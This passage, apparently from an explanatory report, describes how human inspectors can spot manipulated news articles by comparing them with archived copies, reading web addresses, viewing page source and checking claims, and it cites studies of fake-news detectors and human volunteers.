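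Changing a name or number also doesn't alter the writing style, so a reader who doesn't already know the right one can't find the error by reading more carefully. Being able to recognise machine-written prose doesn't help either, because a journalist may have written the text.

Finally, the article may never reach a human inspector. A platform that sends inspectors only the articles its detector is unsure about will miss the detector's confident mistakes, which are common with restyled news. Complaints are more likely to reveal true stories labeled "fake" than false stories that pass as real, because a publisher has no reason to appeal when its false story passes.

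### What an inspector can check

The text alone gives an inspector little evidence of manipulation, so looking for information outside it works better. Each check catches only some manipulations.

| Check | What it can expose | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with the original or an archived copy | Altered reposts, edits after publication | A story that was false from the start |
| Read the exact web address | Cloned sites, borrowed mastheads | False stories on a publisher's own site |
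| View the page's source code | Hidden text, a different headline for link previews | Pages that the server shows only to other visitors |
| Check the claim itself | False claims in any style | News that nobody else has reported yet |

Changes that are hard to notice in an article are easy to find by comparing it with another version. The inspector finds the story on the outlet's own site, or a dated copy in a web archive such as the Wayback Machine, and runs both texts through a program that marks the differences. The inspector then knows which words to check, but a difference isn't proof of manipulation, because news sites correct and update honest stories and often write new headlines for articles they republish.

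Checking the web address catches most impostor sites, including Doppelganger's clones, but readers have to open the page themselves. Mao and colleagues showed that software in a browser can replace everything in a post without changing the address, so a screenshot from someone else isn't reliable evidence of what the post said, even if it shows the correct address.

An inspector can find hidden text in the page's source code. Selecting everything on the page is a quicker way to find text that matches the background colour, because the highlighting makes it visible. Neither method works against cloaking, where the site shows different content to different visitors. An inspector can get around that only by appearing to the site as an ordinary reader.

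Of these methods, checking the claim is the only one that these studies tested for how much it helps human inspectors. Schuster and colleagues gave two volunteers about 100 of the articles that Grover had extended with true or false passages. The volunteer who had only the text reached an F1 of 0.68, slightly below the detector's 0.71. The other, who could consult outside sources, reached 0.84. The gap between the volunteers is unlikely to be due to chance in the sample of articles, but some of it may reflect a difference in their skill, since only one person worked under each condition.

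The sources must also be independent, because three reprints of one report count as one source. Looking things up takes time, so it suits a few widely shared stories better than a thousand comments, many of which make no checkable claim. For comments, Le and colleagues suggest checking the accounts instead, by requiring verified identities or searching for fake profiles.
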